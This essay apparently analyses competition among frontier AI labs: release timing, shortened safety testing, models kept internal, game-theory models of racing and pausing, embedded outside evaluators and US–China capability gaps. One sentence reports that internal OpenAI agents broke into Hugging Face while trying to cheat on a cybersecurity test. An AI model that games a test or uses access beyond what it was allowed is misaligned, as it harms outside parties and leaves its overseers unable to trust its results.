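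Previews also make it harder to say who is leading. When Google announced Carbon, it claimed the top score, 59, on the index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and PYMNTS reported that it had passed Carbon with a score of 65. Carbon led for about two weeks at most if its lead is counted from the preview, but it never led if the count starts at general availability, which came a day after Fable 5.2's release.

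### Do labs time their releases against each other?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called them "dueling models", and Deep News reported that OpenAI had timed its launch to coincide with Anthropic's. In early September, Claude Fable 5.1 came out two days before GPT-6 Astra. Labs would often release models this close together even if they paid no attention to each other, so pairs that look deliberate may be coincidences.

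Suppose four rivals each release a model every 60 days on average, on random dates. In the seven days centred on any given release, the expected number of rival releases is 4 × 7/60, or about 0.47. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.47), or about 37 percent. So a rival's launch within three days of a release would often happen by chance.

Random timing would produce almost as many same-day releases as there were. At the release rates in Amar Ujala's count, treating models that one company released together as one release, chance would give about two days between January and mid-November 2026 on which two of the four companies released models. There were at least three, including 5 February. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both came out on 9 July, and OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, the day Claude Opus 5.5 came out. Labs also tend to avoid weekends, which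 makes shared dates more likely even if no lab is trying to match another's date.

The flagship releases in the table allow a rough test of whether labs time their releases around each other. Anthropic or Google released a flagship within three days of three of OpenAI's nine flagship releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra). If timing were random, there would be 1.7 such matches on average, and three or more about 23 percent of the time. If Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released a day after GPT-6.2 Astra, also counts as a flagship, there are four matches, and the probability of four or more is about 8 percent. With so few releases, only five or more matches would be strong evidence of deliberate timing.

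There seems to be no published statistical study of when frontier labs release models, but finance researchers have compiled release dates to study how markets react. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 frontier releases and 36 lesser ones. Over the release day and the five days after it, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by 1.7 percent for frontier releases and 1.0 percent for the others. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also measures market reactions to releases. Neither paper tests whether labs choose dates with rivals in mind. If releases cluster, both papers' results are harder to interpret, because the days after one lab's launch may include another's.

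A proper test of whether labs react to each other could shift each lab's whole calendar by a random number of weeks, many times over, and compare how often launches fall close together in the shifted calendars and in the real one. This would preserve each lab's own rhythm and preferred weekdays, but it would not separate rivalry from shared causes. For example, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within twelve days in November 2025, and the same three companies released flagships close together again in November 2026. The cause could be rivalry, or companies wanting their products out before the end of the year.

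Prices are better evidence that the labs watch each other. TecAdmin's figures imply that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of text a model processes.) Anthropic cut the price to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, and eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Falling costs might explain both cuts, but they are unlikely to explain why the prices were identical before and after. OpenAI can match a price in a day, whereas the training data for GPT-6.2 Astra ended almost six months before Fable 5.2 came out.

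A lab may be able to bring forward or hold back the launch of a finished model by some days or weeks. Google took the lead on Epoch's index with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and 16 days later OpenAI took it back with o3. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so it cannot have started work on the model in response to Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it may have timed the launch in response.

### Pressure on testing time

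Testing is one of the few steps before a release that a lab can choose to shorten. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing, citing eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days for o3, and sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI's practice of testing intermediate versions of a model still in development.

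OpenAI replied that these versions were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation may well explain part of the change, so the drop from six months to a few days probably overstates how much scrutiny was lost.

The evaluation organisation METR partly supported the report. According to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*, METR said it had "relatively little time" to test o3 before release, and less than it had for o1. This confirms that the testing window was short but doesn't explain why. OpenAI had announced o3 almost four months before launching it, so either it gave testers access late or it finished the commercial version late. Only the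 first would clearly be a decision to rush the testing.

The evidence on competition and testing therefore comes mostly from one company and one model, and by late 2026 some release decisions favored caution over speed. Google staggered Carbon's release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 with tighter cyber safeguards, which it says block some legitimate security work. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved another planned release after internal safety tests.

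In the race model, shorter testing reduces the deployment lag because rivals see the new AI model sooner. Rushing a release therefore makes it riskier but also gives rivals more up-to-date information, though that information does not make an undertested model safer.

### Does the changing lead show oscillation?

The lead would keep changing even if labs ignored each other. Suppose two labs always have equal real capabilities, improve at exactly 14 points a year, and release every 56 days, with each lab's dates halfway between the other's. Each new model then scores about 1.1 points above the other lab's latest release, and the lead changes every four weeks.

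The actual record looks much like this, except that OpenAI was usually ahead. On Epoch's scores, its margin over the best rival model was 7.5 points after o1 in December 2024, then −2.0 after Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.4 after o3, −2.8 after Gemini 3 Pro, 2.0 after GPT-5.2 Pro, 5.8 after GPT-5.5 Pro and −0.8 after Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's largest deficit, 2.8 points, is about ten weeks of progress at the frontier's usual rate.

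OpenAI lost the lead in March 2025, November 2025 and June 2026, twice to Google and once to Anthropic. Three losses are too few to establish a cycle, although they came roughly seven months apart. In the version of the model where every response comes late, a cycle at the edge of stability lasts four times the delay. A seven-month cycle would therefore imply a delay of nearly two months, close to OpenAI's release interval. The frontier's steady growth doesn't show whether the lead oscillates, because in the model the gap can swing while the total stays close to its trend.

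A better test is whether a lab improves faster after falling behind. OpenAI's best score rose by 9.5 points over the two periods in which Google briefly took the lead (December 2024 to April 2025 and August to December 2025) and by 9.6 points over the two periods in which OpenAI stayed ahead throughout. Each pair of periods adds up to 246 days. A response might take longer and appear only in the period after OpenAI lost the lead. Of the four periods, OpenAI's progress was slowest in the one after the first loss, at about 9.5 points a year, and fastest in the one after the second, at about 18.

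On this evidence, the lead changes mostly because several labs improve at similar rates and launch at different times. Their reactions to each other are easiest to see in prices and perhaps in launch dates, which they can change quickly. Labs could also be reacting more slowly, through how hard they train their next models, but four periods of one company's scores are too few to detect this, and the scores cover only models the company chose to release.

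## Hidden models: what rival labs cannot see

A lab may use a model for months before releasing it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. A data leak revealed the model in March, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Anthropic announced it in April, and its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, is dated 7 April. The first model of that class released to the general public, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June.

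The deployment lag was therefore at most five weeks if it ended with the leak, six weeks if it ended with the announcement, and fifteen weeks if it ended when anyone could buy access. Fifteen weeks is more than twice the median interval between Anthropic's flagship releases. During the wait, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both weaker than Mythos, so a rival that tested only models on general sale would have underestimated the company. Anthropic waited mainly for safety rather than secrecy, because it at first thought models of this class were so good at finding security weaknesses that they were too dangerous to release.

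OpenAI has also described models long before it sold anything comparable. In July 2025 it announced that an internal model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release a model with that ability for several months. Both examples became public through a leak or an announcement. Outsiders would not know about a model that was neither leaked nor announced, so the known cases may understate how long labs keep models to themselves.

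### How rivals find out

Labs learn about each other's hidden work in several ways, none of them reliable. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements. But a researcher who left in March won't know about a training run that started in May. Leaks are irregular and may reveal that a model exists without showing how good it is.

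Rivals can test a model directly once it is on sale, though labs have begun to limit what these tests reveal. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and gives deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is identical but lacks these limits, only to vetted partners. A rival can therefore test Fable 5 on ordinary coding but not on AI research, the skill that would best show how fast Anthropic might improve its next model.

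Benchmark scores are noisy as well as late. Suppose all the labs agreed to halve their pace and one secretly kept its usual pace. The frontier usually gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so the cheating lab would pull ahead by about 7 points a year. Its lead would take about five months to exceed the three-point margin of error on a score. If the lab also kept its models internal for fifteen weeks, more than eight months would pass before the public scores gave clear evidence of cheating.

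### What a secret head start is worth

If each lab reacts to its rivals in a fixed way, a lag in seeing their progress never destabilises an otherwise stable race. But if labs choose their speed with profit in mind, a long lag can make it worthwhile to break an agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when this happens.

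Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold.

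Before any disaster, a firm's profit is e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α > β > 0. Firms discount future profits at rate r. Both firms move along the safety threshold at speed g if they pace, and at speed 1 if they race.

The trade-off is easiest to see when the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold. If two level firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. Both firms are better off racing, and neither has a reason to want an agreement, if λ is smaller than the extra growth, while both prefer joint pacing if it is larger.

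A firm might still want to race alone. If its rival keeps pacing, the racing firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, because nothing offsets the gain. Whenever λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, each firm wants the agreement to hold but would gain by breaking it if the rival did not respond. Each firm then keeps to the agreement only because it expects its rival to respond, so the speed of that response matters.

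During a fixed deployment lag L, a new capability earns nothing, creates no risk and stays hidden from the rival. A firm that switches from speed g to speed 1 gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but with both firms at top speed, the lead never shrinks.

The paper's Proposition 4 says when joint pacing can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone:

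- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough. Racing pays even if the rival notices at once.
- If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if L is no longer than a critical value L*. Each firm paces until it sees evidence that the other has raced, and then races for good.
- If the hazard is at or above (1 − g)α, pacing can last at any lag. Cheating adds more risk than it is worth even if the rival never responds, so hiding it does not help.

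When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, the first and last results use an average called the effective hazard. The middle result requires the hazard to stay below (1 − g)α at every distance. Some cases fall between the middle and last conditions, and the proposition does not cover them.

Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it. One firm cannot bring about pacing by slowing down on its own. In one of the paper's examples without a lag, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The firm earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races from the start, but 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races again.

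### A worked example

With a constant hazard, the payoff from cheating has a simple form. Write

m = r − α + βg + λ,  n = r − α + β + λ.

The two payoffs, measured in units of starting profit, are

cheating: 1/m − e^(−mL)(1/m − 1/n),

pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β)).

The critical lag L* makes them equal. With illustrative values of g = 0.5, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and r = 0.3, pacing is worth 5.00 at every hazard, and the two cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.30. The arithmetic is this reference's own.

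| Hazard | Cheating, lag of 1 | Cheating, lag of 3 | Cheating, lag of 6 | Critical lag L* | Lead gained at L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.78 | 6.23 | 8.15 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 | 3.97 | 5.06 | 6.34 | 2.9 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 3.39 | 4.24 | 5.12 | 5.5 | 2.76 |

At a hazard of 0.20, a firm that stays hidden for one time unit loses by cheating, while a firm that stays hidden for three gains slightly. The lead is valuable because it lasts. A lead of 1.44 makes the cheating firm's profits 78 percent higher than those of a firm at the same level whose rival has kept up.

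Faster safety work can make up for slow detection. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at a hazard of 0.20, the critical lag more than doubles, from 2.9 to 6.3. When the safe speed is closer to full speed, a lab gives up less by pacing, and a rival that cheats gains a smaller lead in the same time.

Whether real lags are short enough depends on how long a time unit is. If it is a year, the critical lag of 2.9 units is far longer than the fifteen weeks the public waited for a Mythos-class model. If it is a month, the critical lag is about 88 days, which is shorter than that wait. With monthly units, the profits of two racing firms grow about elevenfold a year, close to the tenfold pace that Amodei gave for Anthropic's revenue. But a hazard of 0.20 a month means a 91 percent chance of disaster within a year, and even the lower cutoff of 0.10 a month means a 70 percent chance. If profits grew that fast,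 firms that cared only about profit would race at any hazard below that cutoff, however well they could see each other.

The firms in the model count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also counted some of the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

### When stopping is permanent

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms that can stop but never restart. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops. In the model, risk comes only from advancing the frontier, so once both firms have stopped, the danger disappears and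 they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a ceiling. Once one firm has stopped, the other can raise its profits by some percentage by taking a further step, but it risks losing everything. The ceiling is the point at which this risk first matches the gain for two firms that are level. Beyond it, a firm would stop as soon as its rival did. Both firms know that either can end the race by stopping, so the frontier does not pass the ceiling in any equilibrium. There is also a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced.

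Competition can push the frontier far even with perfect information. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a prize that grows with their own capability, and the hazard rises over time. If each firm always gets half, the frontier stops at about 1.0. If the more capable firm gets a larger share, the ceiling rises to about 3.5 at one of the settings Fudenberg and Koh plot, and both firms reach it in the equilibrium they compute. The extra 2.5 comes entirely from rivalry, and better monitoring would not remove it.

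Delay in learning that a rival has stopped can add to the danger. Suppose a firm takes a random time to learn this, with detection rate ω and an average wait of 1/ω. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both stop still exist.

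When detection is fast enough, and under some conditions on how profits and risk behave late in the race, the race stops in finite time in every equilibrium. The frontier may still overshoot the ceiling because each firm would rather stop second. The second firm to stop gains only the extra profit it earns before it notices the first stop, and this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/ω, the average detection delay. Both firms lose a fixed proportion of their value for every further moment they both race, so neither will hold out for long for a small gain, and the expected overshoot is at most of order 1/ω. Once detection is fast, halving the average delay roughly halves this limit. A lab with too much compute can cut back, but the frontier cannot come back down because the firms keep the technology they have built.

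### Trust, and why faster detection can backfire

The same paper then lets each firm doubt that its rival would ever stop. With some probability the rival is rational and responds to incentives, and otherwise it races whatever happens. The result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- At low trust, every equilibrium races until disaster.
- At intermediate trust, rational firms can stop together immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
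- At high trust, stopping together is still possible, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice the level needed for high trust, the probability is at most one in four.

Faster detection can at first make it harder for firms to stop racing, though it eventually helps. Suppose the firms have agreed to stop on the same day. Each is tempted to keep racing until it can confirm that the other has stopped. Slow detection discourages this, because the firm would spend a long time exposed to disaster while it waited. Faster detection shortens that exposure, so each firm prefers to wait for proof, and a joint stop can no longer be an equilibrium. With still faster detection, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

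In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, or about an 8 percent chance. The firms can stop together if the average wait is more than about 2.3 time units. Between 2.3 and 0.56, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Stopping can be worthwhile despite the low chance of a rational rival because a safe stop is worth ten units of current profit, while racing forever is worth about 1.2.

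In this example, the paper's thresholds imply that the harmful effect occurs only in a narrow range, when each firm thinks there is a 7 to 12 percent chance that its rival is rational. Below that range the firms race until detection is fast enough to help, and above it faster detection never rules out a stop. Other values would give a different range, but the example gives little reason to keep labs from seeing what their rivals are doing.

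### Where the models differ from the labs

Both papers assume two firms with identical prospects. The argument for the ceiling extends to any number of firms when every firm sees everything, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, but the results about lags and trust cover only two. With five labs, an agreement to pace fails if any one of them gains by cheating, and labs differ in how much they stand to gain from a lead.

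The assumption that everyone knows the risk may matter more. In the worked example, the critical lag is 1.3 at a hazard of 0.15 and 5.5 at a hazard of 0.25. Two labs whose hazard estimates differed this much would disagree about whether a given lag is tolerable, and the less worried one would have reason to cheat. The firms in the model also agree on where the safety threshold is, which nobody can currently measure.

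Assuming a fixed lag could mislead in either direction, because real labs choose how long to hold an AI system back. In the theoretical model, a hidden capability earns nothing until release, so a firm that hid it for longer would wait longer for its reward. A real lab can use an unreleased system to speed up its own research, and so can benefit from secrecy before it sells anything. This makes cheating more attractive than the theoretical model allows.

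The assumption that hidden models are harmless, by contrast, may overstate the benefit of cheating. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how internal OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. If hidden models can cause disasters, a lab that cheats faces that danger from the day it starts racing, so it gains less by cheating.

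Safety also probably doesn't advance at the same speed at every level of capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong, whereas current models provide plenty of useful evidence. If he is right, g depends on how capable the models already are, and a lab that paces too early gets less safety research from doing so.

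The papers also disagree about what a pause achieves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a model above the safety threshold stays dangerous while its developer pauses, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh discuss a version of the *Racing to Ruin* model in which the risk persists after stopping. Firms then stop only if each further step adds enough new risk, so a severe danger that is no longer growing would not restrain them. A uniformly higher risk would prolong the race, because firms would have less of a future to protect.

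*Racing to Ruin* also concedes that the ceiling disappears if firms can restart. Threats to resume could keep a race going past it or enforce an earlier stop. A real lab can restart a paused training run, so the paper fits a permanent halt better than a pause, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is the better guide to labs that slow down and speed up.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

If long lags make cheating worthwhile, firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an outside evaluator who tracks a lab's internal research could shorten or remove the lag.

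Amodei proposed such evaluators in September 2026 as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Each frontier lab would give an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the lab was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. He compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff, and called it the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The later steps depend on other parties, since labs in democratic countries would have to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then have to coordinate.

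In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access, and that the company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This access excludes user data, legal matters and model architecture. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can ask it to redact information in a few defined categories but cannot stop publication.

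The results so far have told rivals little. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what a rival would need to know to judge Anthropic's pace. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it.

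Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands. The gap in the model, however, is between two rivals. The lag may have almost vanished for METR's six employees, but it has hardly changed for OpenAI and Google.

To enforce an agreement on pace, rivals would need to know only whether a lab was moving faster than it had promised. An evaluator could tell them that without revealing the redacted evidence or any research methods. But the labs would first have to agree on a pace and on how to measure it. OpenAI's perplexity data is one possible measure, though it would miss progress from later stages of training.

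OpenAI's arrangements are newer and looser. Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks this may be true, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

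METR has agreements with both companies, so it may learn more about their relative progress than either of them knows. Anthropic's redactions are meant to keep much of that knowledge from other developers.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are numerous or independent enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, though he would still rather have the six than none. Checking a lab's pace is a narrower job than auditing everything. A lab can hardly race without large training runs, and a few people could follow those if the lab showed them all its clusters.

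More staff would not easily make evaluators independent. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Labs also give evaluators access voluntarily, so a lab that wanted to cheat could restrict that access first. Rivals could treat a sudden loss of access as a warning if the evaluators were free to report it.

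Evaluators might help with trust as well as speed. A rival may doubt that a lab would stop, and an evaluator who had seen how the lab makes such decisions could help the rival judge whether it would. That would address the weakness of faster detection in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms that distrust each other prefer to wait for proof.

### Promises that depend on a rival's position

Some safety commitments already depend on how far ahead a lab is. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models. Semafor reported that the February 2026 version dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning resembles the example in which a firm loses by slowing down against a rival that always races.

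Such a rule requires a lab to know its lead, and hidden models make that difficult. Suppose two labs are equally capable and each keeps its best model internal for fifteen weeks. Each knows its own internal model but sees only the other's public one. If both improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, each would see itself as about 4 points ahead.

If a significant lead meant 3 points and each lab took its rival's public score at face value, both would conclude that they were ahead and could pause. If each allowed for what the other was probably hiding, both would conclude that they had no lead, and neither would pause. The labs' actual positions are the same in both cases, and only their guesses about hidden models differ. A lab under commercial pressure has reason to assume that its rival is hiding a strong model, because that assumption justifies continuing.

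The rule also differs from the strategy that sustains pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the version without hidden models, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. Once they are level and at the safety threshold, both keep to the threshold's pace. Under Anthropic's policy as Semafor described it, a leader might slow down, but it would lose its reason to once a rival caught up. Under a rule closer to the model, a lab would hold back when its rivals were level with it and also holding back. The lab would need evidence of its rivals' current pace, which evaluators could in principle supply.

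A lab could instead tie its restraint to rivals' public releases, which anyone can check. Its response would then be late by the full deployment lag, and a rival with a strong internal model could delay that response by postponing the release.

The same policy limits what rivals can learn from Anthropic's safety reports. The published Risk Reports cover every public model, but they cover internal models only when Anthropic decides that they could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. The policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos.

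## What governments know about a rival country's AI

METR can examine Anthropic's research because Anthropic agreed to it, but no government has that kind of access to another country's labs. The United States and China judge each other's progress from public releases, trade records and intelligence, and base their policies on chips, research and safety partly on those judgements.

Governments need to know three things that public debate often conflates. The capability gap is how far one country trails the other. The detection lag is how late one country learns that the other has changed course. The estimation error is how far off a country's estimate of the gap is. A government might lead by eight months, learn of a rival's speed-up four months after it began, and misjudge its lead by three months in either direction. The race model can represent the gap and the lag but not the error.

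### How far China trails

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. An earlier evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the widest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity.

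Epoch AI's estimate is close to CAISI's. At the start of 2026, it found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Release timing explains part of that range. The gap widens when an American lab releases a stronger model and narrows when a Chinese lab does, so a gap measured just before a Chinese release is larger than one measured a week later.

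A gap of eight months means that the Chinese model matches what the American frontier could do eight months earlier. China would not necessarily catch up in eight months, because the gap would persist if both countries improved at the same rate. The estimate is also imprecise, since the margin of error on one score from Epoch's index equals about two and a half months of frontier progress. Comparing two scores with independent errors widens the margin to about three and a half months.

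Both estimates cover only public models. The gap between the best models inside the labs is

internal gap = public gap + American deployment lag − Chinese deployment lag,

with each lag counted until public release. If American labs hold models for fifteen weeks, as long as the public waited for a Mythos-class model, and Chinese labs release at once, a public gap of eight months is an internal gap of eleven and a half. If only the Chinese labs wait, it is four and a half. American officials can ask American labs about the first lag, and Chinese officials can ask Chinese labs about the second. A government that counts only the hidden models it knows about will therefore overrate its own side.

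After the Trump–Xi meeting in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is consistent with a model gap of eight months, because Chinese labs have trained on American chips and have learned to use them efficiently. Because of the chip lag, today's model gap is a poor guide to the gap after several more years of chip restrictions.

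Officials also have reasons to present the numbers in a particular way. When NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the earlier evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek trailed far behind. The announcement served as an argument for buying American AI.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek caused the best-known surprise in this competition in January 2025, although it had published most of the relevant facts beforehand. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the US restricted their sale to China in 2022. In May 2024 its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. On 20 November it released a preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite, and claimed it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1-preview on mathematics tests.

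V3 followed on 26 December. DeepSeek's technical report said the final training run used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report said this excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek released the full reasoning model, R1, with open weights on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock-market history.

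By that day, V3's cost figure had been public for 32 days, R1 for a week and the preview for more than two months. Specialists had discussed it in December. The delay that mattered was between publication and general attention, and spying on DeepSeek would not have shortened it.

Many people also misread V3's cost because they compared one training run with the entire budgets of American labs. Amodei argued that month that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the normal fall in the price of training. He ran a competitor and wanted tighter chip controls, so he had reasons to play DeepSeek down. But Epoch AI and CAISI reached similar estimates of the gap a year or more later. If he was right, China had not jumped ahead of its trend, and the people most surprised were those who had greatly overestimated the gap.

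American companies changed their products first. Altman promised to bring forward some releases, and OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, about when it had said in December that it would. In February it began showing users more of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek's R1 did. Altman conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August 2025 the company published its first open-weight language models since 2019. Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call, and several agencies and states barred its app from official devices. In April 2025 Washington required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. DeepSeek strengthened the case for the April rule, but officials had already tightened chip controls without it in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

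Spending plans barely changed. Before the market fell, Microsoft announced about $80 billion for its fiscal year on 3 January, OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate project on 21 January, and Meta announced $60 billion to $65 billion on 24 January. Microsoft and Meta kept to their plans afterwards. Alphabet and Amazon announced about $75 billion and $100 billion in the first week of February, more than analysts had expected, which is the best evidence for an effect. But a company can hardly find sites, power and chips for tens of billions of dollars of extra capacity in a week, so those plans were probably almost complete before the surprise.

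Investors' immediate worry was that cheap training would reduce the need for chips. Executives such as Microsoft's Satya Nadella answered that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. DeepSeek therefore probably did not raise American capital spending in 2025, though it may have made cuts harder to justify to politicians. It is more likely to have raised spending in China. On 24 February, Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) of investment over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. But Xi Jinping had met the heads of China's large technology companies a week earlier to encourage them, which may also have prompted the investment.

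The episode gives little sign that American compute reacts strongly to a rival (a large k in the race model). Customer demand and existing plans, which the model counts in g, explain the spending at least as well.

### Building against the high end

A government that has been surprised once tends to add a margin to its next estimate. Suppose its last reliable figure for a rival's compute, now a year old, was 100 units, and it believes that compute has since grown by 50 to 150 percent. The central estimate is 200. A planner who matches the high end, 250, will on average build about 25 percent more than the rival has, even though the estimate is unbiased. If the last figure is two years old, the same annual growth rates give a range of 225 to 625 around a central estimate of 400. The high end is then 56 percent above the central estimate, more than twice the excess at one year.

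Seeing a rival late does not by itself destabilise a race that would otherwise be stable, nor does it move the settling point. A margin does move it. If each side responds to the rival's level plus a margin m, each of Richardson's equations gains a term km, which acts just like a larger grievance. Two equal sides then settle higher by

km / (a − k).

With a = 1.0 and k = 0.6, a margin of 10 units raises each side's level by 15, because each side responds to a level that includes the other's margin. Both sides settle at this higher level, so it is not strictly an overshoot. The overshoot comes when better information shrinks the margin, which leaves both sides above the level they now want.

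Adding a margin can still be sensible. If each unit of shortfall does four times as much harm as each unit of excess, building to the 80th percentile of the estimate minimizes the expected harm. For a normal distribution, that is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. A country that overbuilds by following this rule has acted reasonably given its own aims, although the two countries together may have wasted a great deal.

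### Dreadnoughts and missiles

Planners built against the high end in two well-documented arms races, and the records show how far the forecasts missed.

| Forecast | Date forecast | Forecast number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| German dreadnoughts (British Admiralty, 1909) | Spring 1912 | 17, possibly 21 | 9, rising to 13 by the end of the year |
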